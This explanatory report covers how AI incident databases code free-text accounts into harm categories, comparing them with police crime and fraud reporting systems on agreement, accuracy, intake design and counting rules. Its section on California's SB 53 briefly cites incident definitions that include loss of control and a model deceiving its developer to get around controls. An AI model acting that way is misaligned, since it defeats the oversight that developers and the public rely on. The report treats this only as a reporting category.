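# Coding free-text AI incident reports into fixed harm categories: lessons from police and consumer-fraud records

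## Free-text reports, fixed categories and the databases that use them

AI incident databases collect written accounts of events in which an AI system harmed someone or came close to it. These accounts can be news stories, court filings, company statements or complaints from the people harmed. To count and compare them, people or software assign each one to categories from a fixed list. This process is called coding, and the list, with its structure and definitions, is called a taxonomy. Police forces and consumer-protection agencies have coded millions of crime and fraud reports over decades. Auditors have rechecked some of those records to see how often police forces coded them wrongly, but similar checks have barely begun for AI incidents.

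A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the difficulty. In January 2020 police there arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams over the theft of five watches from a shop, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. He spent 30 hours in jail. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI harms, lists the case as *Incident 74*, with eleven supporting articles. An automatic classifier labelled the entry "Unequal performance across groups", a category in the discrimination and toxicity domain of a taxonomy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

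At least two of the taxonomy's six other domains would also fit. A coder could pick "AI system safety, failures & limitations" if they think the false match is the main problem, or "Human-computer interaction" if they think the officers trusted the software too much. The choice depends largely on which articles the coder reads. A single wrong match cannot show that software performs worse on one group than on another, so the evidence for the discrimination label has to come from the surrounding coverage. For instance, one of the eleven articles cites the Detroit police's own statistics to show that officers had used the technology almost exclusively against Black people that year.

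The same entry also has an older set of codes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The system's level of autonomy in that set is "High", which CSET defines as no human taking part in executing the action. But people made this arrest, and AIID lists the software among "decision support systems", which CSET's definitions would put at "low". The "High" code is defensible only if "the action" means the match and not the arrest.

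A second database would not necessarily settle the question either. The OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) concerns a different arrest, of a woman whose lawsuit blames a false match and whose account the police deny. Its automated explanation lists the harm as emotional distress and a violation of rights. Two very similar events could therefore be filed under discrimination in one database and under rights in another. AIID allows for such differences by hosting several taxonomies. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), this approach rests on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

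### What coding gains and what it loses

Coding reports into fixed categories makes it possible to count them by type, which is the main reason to do it even when the full text is available. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the incidents in AIID's reports. With these labels, MIT found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share rises, falls or comes and goes. These shares measure press attention, and they could not be calculated without the themes.

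Codes also help people find similar cases and set priorities. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes an AIID tool that retrieves past incidents using codes for what the system was for, how it worked and how it failed. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that security analysts use harm categories to rank threats by impact.

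Fixed categories leave out detail, and sometimes that detail matters. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about bereavement fares, and he overpaid for his flights. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The machine label in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* is "False or misleading information", while the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) describes the harm as financial. Both are correct, since the first describes the fault in the chatbot's output and the second the customer's loss. But a researcher who counted financial harms from the first label alone would miss the case.

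Coding a report into fixed categories also loses its uncertainty. AIID's editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title when the facts are in dispute, but a category has no room for either word. Some taxonomies give coders a separate way to record this uncertainty. One of those on AIID lets them mark a cause of failure as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. This helps only if whoever later counts the codes looks at the marks.

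### The AI databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs AIID. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the collection. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which require a specific event, harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They write the title, date, description and parties, while outside contributors supply the taxonomies and are responsible for them. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the editors' fields were filled in for nearly every incident but the taxonomy codes were incomplete. Human coding has lagged well behind collection. When Paeth and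 colleagues wrote, CSET's harm taxonomy had been applied to 214 of more than 750 incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a more automated method in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which scans 150,000 news sources for stories about AI incidents. The software groups articles into events and classifies each article as describing an incident (actual harm), a hazard (possible harm) or neither. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each event takes the most common label among its articles, so an event is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe one. A language model then writes the event's summary and assigns the type and severity of harm.

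AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. It describes its repository as an independent, public-interest initiative on incidents and controversies driven by AI, algorithms and automation. Its definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm, and, like AIID, it accepts submissions from the public.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from AIID. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, which counts about 1,600 incidents, a language model classifies the raw reports by risk, cause, severity and other features. The labels on AIID's own pages for the Detroit and Air Canada cases are machine-made in this way. Because the tracker misses whatever AIID missed, a chart from the tracker is not independent evidence for a pattern found by searching AIID.

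### The crime and fraud systems

Of the record systems compared here, police recorded crime in England and Wales has the best-documented errors. The 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police follow the Home Office Counting Rules, a national rulebook on when and how to record a crime. The Home Office, the interior ministry, collates the records, and the Office for National Statistics publishes the totals every quarter. A separate police inspectorate audits samples of the underlying cases. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation withdrew its quality mark from these figures in 2014 over doubts about the data. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, which the regulator published in 2024, was a first step towards restoring the mark.

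In the United States, the FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting Program has gathered figures from police agencies since 1930. For most of that time, agencies sent monthly totals. Under the current system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System, agencies submit a record of each incident with its offences, victims and property, which gives researchers much more to check.

Fraud usually has its own reporting channel. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report fraud and cybercrime to Report Fraud, the national service that succeeded Action Fraud and is run by the City of London Police. The Office for Statistics Regulation left fraud out of its 2024 review because fraud is recorded differently from other crimes.

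The Consumer Sentinel Network belongs to the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. It pools reports that consumers file with the Commission and with other bodies, such as the Better Business Bureaus, and gives law-enforcement agencies access to them for investigations. The Commission does not verify individual reports. In this respect, Consumer Sentinel is the closest of the four to an AI incident database, since both contain allegations.

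### Agreement and accuracy

Coders need a codebook as well as a taxonomy. The codebook gives written rules for which category applies, with inclusions, exclusions and examples. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* tells users that before they apply its general framework to data, they should specify it in enough detail for a coder to extract everything the analysis needs. Checking whether coders apply the rules correctly also requires a reference label for each report, meaning the code that counts as correct. A panel of experts usually sets this label.

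Suppose two coders read the same 20 reports and give each one a single code: fraud, false information or privacy. An expert panel has already decided that eight are fraud, eight are false information and four are privacy. Several of the fraud reports describe a scammer using a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money. The codebook has no rule for cloned voices, so both coders reasonably treat a fake voice as false information. The misclassification matrix below compares Coder A's codes with the panel's.

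| Reference label | A coded fraud | A coded false information | A coded privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| False information | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

Coder A's correct codes lie on the diagonal and total 3 + 7 + 4 = 14 out of 20, an accuracy of 70%. Coder B gives the same codes, except that B correctly codes the one false-information report that A coded as fraud, so B's accuracy is 75%. The two coders agree on 19 of the 20 reports, or 95%.

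Both coders report far fewer than the true eight frauds (A finds four and B finds three), and on five reports they agree with each other and are both wrong. A database that published only the 95% figure would still look very reliable. Adding more coders with the same codebook would probably not help, since they would meet the same gap in the rules and might well fill it in the same way. The matrix is more useful here than either percentage because it shows where the errors are. The coders are recording fraud as false information, and one new rule about cloned voices would fix most of these errors. The matrix also shows errors that totals can hide. If A had coded five frauds as false information and five false-information reports as fraud, A's totals would have matched the panel's exactly, with half the reports in the wrong category.

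Low agreement, by contrast, always limits accuracy. When each report takes one code, two coders who disagree about it cannot both be right. If they agree on only 60% of reports, their average accuracy can be at most 80%, which requires both to be right whenever they agree and one to be right whenever they differ. High agreement, however, does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. The same caution applies to OECD AIM's rule that an event takes the most common label among its articles. If several outlets rewrite one agency story, their articles are likely to get the same label, so the majority is little better evidence than a single article's label.

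Reference labels can also be wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers coded ten incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus labels. The team scored eight language models against those labels. The procedure is sensible, but discussion can only correct mistakes on which the reviewers disagree. If both had misread an incident in the same way, their error would have become the reference label, and a model that coded the incident correctly would have been marked wrong. At CSET, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, two annotators code every incident independently, a peer reviews the result, and a random selection goes through quality control, but CSET still warns that mistakes happen. Paeth and colleagues conclude from that work that better definitions and examples reduce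 the variation between annotators but do not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

### Three kinds of error

The invented example covers only a report that is already in the collection but has the wrong code. Two other errors can distort a count just as badly, and recoding will not reveal them.

Some incidents never enter the database. The victim may tell nobody, journalists may not take up the story, or the agency may receive a report and fail to record it. Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage, and to under-represent harm to marginalised groups and harm inside private organisations. They warn that an absence of records for a country or sector is not evidence that it had no incidents. In police statistics, the inspectorate's headline measure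 is "crime recording accuracy", the extent to which forces record the crimes reported to them when they should. Despite its name, it mainly measures omission, so a force could score well and still put many crimes in the wrong category. It also doesn't cover crimes that nobody reports, for which England and Wales has a separate household survey.

A wrong code is hard to spot because it is usually still a valid category. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that the Home Office's routine checks cannot establish whether a force has recorded the right crime. An auditor has to read the case to find out. The same must hold for an AI database, where "False or misleading information" will pass any automatic format check whether or not it fits the incident.

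Finally, the account itself may be wrong, so a coder who follows the codebook exactly can still produce a false record. Under the AIID guide, editors should revise an entry, and may have to reclassify or remove it, when later reporting undermines the account, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged or by disputing a finding that a video was a deepfake. Often there is no later reporting. Paeth and colleagues note that the editors work from public sources, which may leave out how the system was built or how many people it harmed. Saying that AI caused the harm also implies a claim about what would have happened without it, which even an investigator with full access may be unable to establish.

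The three errors look the same in a published total. The share of fraud and scams in the MIT tracker has risen, for example, and it seems likely that AI-enabled fraud really has grown faster than other harms. But journalists may also have become keener to cover it, and some victims may blame a cloned voice for a call that a human impersonator made. MIT also found that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. If the language model tends to file political deepfakes under fraud and manipulation instead of misinformation, the spread of deepfakes would raise the fraud share even if fraud hadn't changed. MIT cautions that the underlying reports are voluntary and uneven in quality, and that some misclassified incidents probably remain. Rereading a sample of the coded reports would test whether the model misfiles deepfakes, but checking for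 the other two errors requires evidence from outside the database.

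## Who writes the account and who picks the code

Coders work from an account that someone else wrote, and often that person has already picked a code. In a fraud system, the writer may be the victim, a call handler, a police officer or a bank. In an AI incident database, the writer is usually a journalist, although new laws will add reports from companies. These people know different things, and they will still answer when a form asks for something they don't know. Britain's fraud-reporting service replaced its intake design in December 2025, so it offers some evidence of how intake design affects the records.

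### Victims choosing from the official list

Under the old service, Action Fraud, victims could report by phone or through an online form. City of London Police told the Office for Statistics Regulation that the service received about 40,000 reports a month, roughly 65% of them online. The online form made victims choose the offence themselves from the 62 categories of fraud in the Home Office's counting rules, so on those figures they picked the initial code for about 26,000 reports a month.

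In its April 2025 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation called this approach problematic because it relied on victims knowing what type of offence they had suffered. Many victims don't know. For the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), the polling company Ipsos interviewed 56 victims. Each entered the study under the main type of crime they said they had experienced: cyber crime, online fraud or offline fraud. After interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, the researchers concluded that 30 of the 56 had experienced more than one of these types, most often cyber crime with online fraud (18 cases). Victims who lost money after someone broke into an account typically described only the fraud, because they were concentrating on getting the money back.

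The sample was small, and nearly all the participants had said the crime affected them a fair amount or a great deal, so 30 in 56 is not an estimate for victims in general. But the researchers needed at least an hour of conversation to find these combinations. A victim filling in a form alone is unlikely to notice that a hacked email account made the later scam possible, and if they only have to name one offence, they have no reason to look for another.

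The form itself may have added to the confusion. Survey designers often use cognitive testing, in which people explain how they understand each question. According to Correia (2022), in *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data*, Action Fraud's questionnaire was never tested this way. Nobody therefore knew how closely victims' understanding of the categories matched what the Home Office intended.

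City of London Police told the regulator that its main challenge in recording fraud accurately was wrong classification by the call centres, even though call handlers can ask follow-up questions, which should have made the coding of phone reports better. The force published neither an error rate nor its internal audits, so it is unclear whether phone reports had worse codes than online ones. Still, the complaint suggests that having an employee choose the code is not enough if that employee has to apply a rulebook that the force itself considers too complex. Correia also points to concerns about the training of some call-centre staff. A police team had to reread and, where possible, recode the many reports that ended up as "other fraud".

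### Layers of interpretation

The victim often doesn't write the account. Correia examined two samples of Action Fraud reports from Welsh police forces, about 29,000 in all, and found that the descriptions were in several voices. A report that the victim typed into the website had one layer of interpretation, the victim's own. It had two if a call operator or police officer wrote down what the victim told them, and three if an officer's notes then went to an operator. Someone else reporting to the officer on the victim's behalf could add a fourth.

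Suppose a woman tells her son that a caller claiming to be from her bank knew her recent transactions. The son reports the call to a police officer but leaves out this detail because he doesn't see why it matters. The officer passes the report to an operator, who records a telephone scam. The caller's knowledge of her transactions was the only sign that someone had got into her account before the call, and no later coder can recover that detail from the record, however good the codebook is.

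Correia argues that these layers damage the free-text description more than the fields with numbers or fixed options. This is plausible for a date or a victim's age, but less convincing for the offence code, since an operator who picks the code relies on the same second-hand story as the description. The descriptions also gave coders very different amounts of text to work with. In the earlier sample, they ranged from five to 2,033 characters, with a median of 492.

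Even facts that victims should know well were often missing. The amount of direct financial loss was blank in 30% of the earlier sample and 27% of the later one. A blank could mean that the victim had lost nothing or did not yet know the loss. Correia proposes asking first whether there was a loss, with the options "yes", "no" and "not known", so that analysts don't have to guess what a blank means.

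It was also hard to tell from the records how many layers of retelling there had been. Action Fraud accepted reports from many kinds of proxy, and local forces could not easily pick out the reports that went ahead without the victim's confirmation. A coder who can't tell a first-hand account from a third-hand one has no basis for trusting one more than the other. Any incident database could avoid this problem by recording who wrote each account and what they based it on.

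### Codes that come with the sender

Two industry bodies also send fraud reports to the police, and victims don't choose the code in either case. Members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention service, investigate a case before they file it and must meet a standard of proof. Cifas's fraud types are similar but not identical to the Home Office's. Police had begun mapping one set of codes to the other so that they could record Cifas reports as crimes, according to the Office for National Statistics' action plan, *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025).

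All intelligence reports from UK Finance, the trade association for banks and other financial firms, receive the same code, which covers fraud involving cheques, plastic cards and online bank accounts. ONS explains in its July 2026 user guide that this keeps the counting consistent. The code mostly identifies the organisation that sent the report. For the year to June 2026, ONS counted around 1 million reports from UK Finance, 405,990 from Cifas and 348,944 frauds reported directly to the police service. A chart combining all three would put more than half of the reports in one category, however varied the underlying frauds were.

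AI databases could easily repeat this mistake if they started importing reports in bulk. A batch from a medical regulator might arrive with every report coded "physical harm", and a batch from a privacy regulator with every report coded "privacy". A chart of incidents by harm type would then partly reflect which regulators had agreed to share data.

### Asking questions instead

Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation had described the planned design as question-based, unlike the old form, where the victim chose the offence. Such a form might ask whether money left an account, whether the victim approved the payment, who the caller claimed to be and whether anyone else had logged in to the victim's email. Software or staff would then work out the offence from the answers, so the victim could report what happened without knowing the law.

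This approach also lets analysts recode old reports from the stored answers if the Home Office splits a category in two. If victims had chosen from the old list, analysts would have only the old category. The risk is that a faulty rule will miscode every report with the same answers, whereas victims choosing for themselves wouldn't all make the same mistake. Analysts are also limited to the questions on the form. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Action Fraud couldn't ask victims whether the fraud was linked to the pandemic, because changing the system was difficult and expensive. City of London Police expected the new system to be much easier to change.

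In the current version, software classifies each online report as a crime or an incident as soon as the victim submits it, according to ONS. Deciding whether a report counts as a crime is simpler than deciding which of dozens of offences it describes. A registrar at City of London Police has the final say on recording decisions.

The clearest first-year evidence is on hacked accounts. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* covers the police's first annual assessment under the new service. The number of victims who reported losing money to an account hack rose from 226 to 2,325 in the year to March 2026, and their total losses rose from £1.2 million to £6.3 million. Police attributed much of the increase to changes in reporting, and noted that 92% of these reports came in the second half of the year, which overlaps with the move to the new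 system.

The timing alone is weak evidence, since that half-year began two months before the launch, but other figures support the police's explanation. In the household crime survey, which a new reporting form cannot affect, unauthorised access to personal information rose 29% in the year to June 2026, according to ONS. The survey covers a slightly different period and includes hacks that cost the victim nothing, but its figure is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in victims who lost money. The average loss in these reports also fell, from roughly £5,300 to £2,700, as one would expect if the new service was picking up smaller losses that the old one had missed.

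The new intake seems to have changed what the records contain, probably for the better in this category, but there is little evidence on whether it gives reports the right code more often. ONS describes the redesigned system as a more accurate reflection of how victims report, but warns that year-on-year changes may come from recording changes as well as real trends. City of London Police's *policing plan public facing performance summary q4* gives no like-for-like figures on repeat fraud victims because the force was still refining its data platforms. The police inspectorate has no plans to audit fraud recording. The City of London Police figures show that the average time to review a report and update the victim fell from 37 days to five, but faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

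The new form doesn't help victims who don't know they were hacked, either, because a question about suspicious logins works only if the victim has noticed one. As The Record explains, these victims may report only the scam, and the loss is then recorded as fraud.

### Three American designs

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about financial companies, lets the complainant choose a product, such as a mortgage or a credit card, and then an issue from a menu for that product. Victims also choose the code at Action Fraud, but the Bureau's options are much closer to what a complainant knows. Most people know whether they have a mortgage, and the issues are in everyday language, such as "Incorrect information on your report" for a credit report. The resulting counts reliably describe what people complained about, but they don't establish that the information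 was incorrect.

Consumer Sentinel sorts its reports by product and service codes that the Federal Trade Commission maintains. Many of the reports come from other organisations, each with its own form and categories, so someone has to fit those categories to the agency's list. A report can therefore be categorised twice before anyone counts it. If the first set of categories combines two types of fraud, coders can separate them only by going back to the text.

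The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center leaves more of the choice of crime type to its staff. Complainants describe the incident and give details of payments and suspects. According to the notes in the Center's annual reports, analysts then review complaints as appropriate, assign the crime type and adjust the reported loss. Of the three designs, this is the closest to what an AI incident database needs, because it keeps the complainant's facts apart from the analyst's judgement. It is also the most expensive, since the Center received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024 and reading each one closely would take a very large staff.

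A product menu like the Bureau's would be less helpful for AI incidents. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can usually name the chatbot, but someone turned down by an employer or landlord may not know that software was involved.

### How an AI incident reaches a coder

People who submit reports to AIID are usually passing on an article, and they don't choose the harm category. Coders or a language model choose it after the editors have written up the incident. AIID therefore avoids Action Fraud's main mistake. But each stage adds interpretation, and the person harmed is often several steps away from the record.

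In the Air Canada case, for instance, the customer gave his account to a tribunal, which wrote a decision. Journalists summarised the decision, AIID's editors summarised the journalists' reports, and a model assigned the code. By Correia's method of counting, that makes at least four layers before the coding starts. But some layers improve the account. The tribunal tested the customer's claim against evidence and the airline's reply, which no Action Fraud operator could have done. For AI incidents, the number of layers matters less than what each one did to the account, and a database should record whether the account is based on the work of a court, a regulator or only a reporter.

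The MIT tracker's model reads the original reports as well as the editors' summary. The OECD's automated monitor works without a human submitter or editor. Neither system can question the person harmed, so it can't obtain details that the articles omit, such as how an arrest was made or what a chatbot said. A fraud call handler can ask the caller for missing details during the call.

### Reports that companies must file

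New laws could supply some of the technical facts that news stories lack. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened once they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the company learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

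The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company is the first coder, since it decides whether an event fits one of these outcomes and whether its system was a likely cause. To protect the evidence, the company may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authorities.

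Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower group, the developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke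 deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A Californian report must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer therefore has to justify its choice of code, and officials can check that justification as well as the label. Members of the public can report through the same channel, but they will rarely be able to explain why an event meets the definition. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so AIID's editors can't code from them unless someone publishes the details.

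New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. With so little time, a first report's account of the cause is likely to be provisional. Those who maintain a database of such reports should expect the code to change and should keep the earlier version.

These laws would not cover most of the incidents AIID collects. The Air Canada chatbot was not a high-risk system in the European sense, and its error was far below California's threshold. An arrest like the one in Detroit might qualify in Europe as a breach of fundamental rights, but the software's provider would probably first hear of it from the police force or the press. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to inform the provider of serious incidents, so the provider's report would be based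 on an account from the police force that made the arrest.

### What each reporter can know

| Reporter | Usually knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud victim | Amount lost, dates, method of contact and payment, what the caller said | Offence type, whether a hack came first, whether a voice or video was AI-made |
| Journalist | Who used the system, what each side alleges, any court or police action | Logs, software version, technical cause |
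| Developer | Software version, inputs and outputs, safeguards in place | What happened to the person afterwards, how staff used the output |
| Organisation using the system | Its own procedures, who acted on the output | Why the system produced that output |

The organisations in the last row are easy to overlook because few intake systems ask them for a report, yet some codes depend more on their information than on anyone else's. The Detroit entry's code for a high level of autonomy depends on whether officers treated the software's match as a lead or as a decision. The software's developer might have a log of the match, but only the police would know what the officers did with it.

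Developers and the organisations that use their systems also have an interest in which code is chosen. A developer may prefer "user error" to "system failure", and an employer or police force may prefer the reverse. Either could be right, and they often have the best evidence, but they should supply it and let someone else choose the code. Victims have interests too, most obviously in compensation, though this is more likely to affect what they emphasise than how much they say they paid.

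AI-enabled fraud shows how to divide the work between the person who writes the account and the person who picks the code. City of London Police counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Some victims believed that criminals had used a cloned voice to get past a bank's telephone security, though they could hardly have observed this. Another invested after watching a video of a celebrity endorsing a scheme, and learned only later, from warnings about the scam, that the video was probably AI-generated. The figure therefore counts victims' beliefs about AI. It may be too high if some of the voices were human, or too low if victims didn't notice good fakes. The reporting system also changed during the year, which makes the increase harder to interpret.

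A better form would ask the victim what they saw or heard and why they think AI was involved. A trained coder would then add an attribute tag beside the main category, with separate values for "victim suspects AI", "evidence supports AI" and "not known". The victim's original belief would stay in the record, and analysts could choose which values to count.

The same test works for the other codes. Reporters can fill in fields for things they saw, did or have on file, such as a date, a payment, a software version or the text of a chatbot's answer. Trained coders should assign the type of offence or harm, the cause, the severity and the level of autonomy, because each requires comparing the facts with a definition. Action Fraud's call centres show that giving employees a long list of categories does not make them trained coders. Coders need rules that fit the cases, enough of the original account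 to apply them, and permission to answer "not known". They will often need that answer for AI incidents, because the facts that decide the cause and the level of autonomy are often in company or police files that no journalist has seen.

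## Deciding what counts as one incident and which harm is recorded

The AIID entry for the Detroit case draws on eleven articles about one arrest of one man. It adds eleven to a total if editors count articles, one if they count arrests, and one or two if they count harms, depending on whether his time in jail and the violation of his rights are separate harms. Before coding starts, editors have to choose this unit of count and write a rule for events that fit several categories. These choices, which police forces have been making for decades, can change a total far more than coding errors do.

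### How police count crimes

*Crime recording rules for frontline officers and staff* (2024) lists three rules that police in England and Wales use to decide how many crimes to record. Under the "one crime per victim" rule, police record three crimes if an attacker injures three people. Under the finished incident rule, they normally record a series of offences by the same person against the same victim as one crime if the victim reports them together. Under the principal crime rule, they record only the most serious crime when an incident involves several types.

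According to Correia, police deciding which crime is the most serious generally rank violent crimes above property crimes, a group that includes fraud and computer misuse. Between two property crimes, they choose the one with the higher maximum sentence. If the maximums are equal, they choose the one likely to bring the heavier sentence in practice.

Fraud usually carries a heavier penalty than hacking, so if a criminal breaks into someone's email account and uses it to trick them out of money, the police tend to record only a fraud. Correia points out that the figures therefore understate computer misuse even when everyone follows the rules. If the 18 victims in the Ipsos interviews who had experienced both cyber crime and online fraud had each made a single report, most would probably have been counted only as fraud victims. Rereading the reports would not correct this, because "fraud"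 is the right code under the rules.

Correia's remedy is to tell local forces whether a computer offence made each fraud possible. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, a chapter of its 2025 review, the replacement for Action Fraud was expected to let staff flag a crime as cyber-enabled. Such a flag is an attribute tag, which records the hack without counting it as a second crime.

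The rule of one crime per victim is also harder to apply to fraud than to assault, because it is less obvious who the victim is. Correia gives several examples. If someone ignores a phishing email, the police record a "crime-related incident", which does not count towards the crime total. If the person acts on the email, or the fraudsters target them repeatedly, it becomes a crime even if they lose nothing. Repeated payments to the same advance-fee fraudsters, for rewards that never arrive, count as one crime if the victim reports them all together, even if they go back years. But hacking generally counts once for each device or account, so three hacked accounts add three crimes. An analyst searching these records for repeat victims will find the hacking victim much more easily than the advance-fee victim, who may have suffered for longer.

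Police forces became more limited in how many crimes they could record per report in June 2023, except for fraud, which has its own counting rules. Until then, most forces recorded up to two crimes when a victim made a report, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Home Office Counting Rules Briefing* (2024). Now they record only the most serious. A woman who reported an assault, a theft and a broken door would typically have added two crimes to the total in May 2023 and one in July. The Commissioner's *Letter to Policing Minister Chris Philp* (2024) objects that domestic abuse is rarely a one-off incident and that victims typically report several crimes at once. The rule therefore removes more offences from their records than from the records of someone who reports only a stolen bicycle, for example.

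The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Under its Hierarchy Rule, the FBI's old summary system counted only one offence per incident. The incident-based system that replaced it records several. According to the National Academies' *Remaining Methodology and Implementation Issues for Modern Crime Statistics*, police chiefs' most common objection was that counting more offences would look like a crime wave. Cost was another major reason why fewer than 40% of agencies were taking part thirty years after the new system began. Agencies that had switched gave the National Academies' panel the impression that large jumps in recorded crime were uncommon.

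The American approach of recording every offence has a practical advantage for anyone designing a new database, because analysts can change the counting rule later and recalculate earlier years to match. They can still apply the Hierarchy Rule to recover the old count, but they could not recover the other offences if only the most serious one had been recorded.

### One fraud, three reports

A clear unit of count does not prevent the same event from being counted twice. A bank that belongs to both Cifas and UK Finance may report one fraud to both, and the customer may also report it to the police. The Office for Statistics Regulation warns that this could lead to double or triple counting. ONS has told users that experts think the overlap is small, but when the regulator reported in 2025, nobody had ever matched the Cifas and UK Finance records to check. The regulator thought duplication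 was probably greater between those two than between either of them and Action Fraud.

For the year to June 2026, the three sources together reported about 1.75 million frauds in England and Wales. The number of separate frauds could range from about 1 million, if UK Finance had also reported every fraud in the other two sources, to 1.75 million, if none overlapped. Neither extreme is realistic. The experts' view suggests a figure near the top of the range, but it is still an opinion. Correia notes that Action Fraud sent victims of card and bank-account fraud to their bank and did not record their reports, which limits the overlap. However, some victims reported losses that were later refunded, so some frauds could still be counted twice.

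City of London Police told the regulator that the old system could not cross-reference its records with those of the two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. The force expected Report Fraud to make this possible and called the work important and necessary. The regulator recommended that the force investigate the overlap with the two bodies' records, and that ONS publish the findings.

Checking for duplicates requires individual records, but at the time of the review the Home Office received only totals from all three sources. Even with individual records, a victim and a bank may give different dates for the same fraud, or different losses if one reports before a refund and the other after. Strict matching rules would miss these pairs, but loose ones would merge separate frauds with similar sums. The police should therefore have someone read a sample of the matches and near-matches before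 subtracting any duplicates from the total.

AI incident databases have the same problem on a smaller scale. AIID and OECD AIM both rely heavily on news stories, so adding their totals would count many events twice.

### Grouping reports into AI incidents

AIID editors remove duplicates as they work. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a report is a piece of evidence, and reports about the same event share one incident number. Later lawsuits, recalls and apologies do not create new incidents. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. Editors who can't tell whether an event is new should keep the report and ask for a review.

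Repeated failures are harder to count. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) imagined a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that misidentifies many people. If editors wrote up each misidentification as a separate incident, they would soon be overwhelmed. If they wrote up only the first, the records would not show the scale of the harm. McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant", a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. A variant's number is added after that of the original incident, so a hypothetical "AIID:74.2" would be a variant of the Detroit case. In December 2022, when AIID held slightly over 400 incidents, they expected generative models to make the growth curve almost vertical.

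In the current guide, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to link two events as "related incidents", rather than record one as a variant of the other, if the system in either event is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially. The second Detroit arrest, from the OECD's database, would be a good candidate for a variant if the same software produced both false matches, but a link is safer if the software is unknown. Editors may also create a full incident for a repeated failure when a variant would obscure a distinct place, actor or official response. AIID's incident count therefore depends partly on which repeats the editors found historically significant.

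The guide also allows some entries to overlap. A disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it can each have an entry if the deepfake has its own date, victim or consequences worth finding separately. This is sensible for someone searching the database, but a researcher who adds up the entries will count the deepfake twice. The guide tells editors to link the two records, so a careful researcher can remove one.

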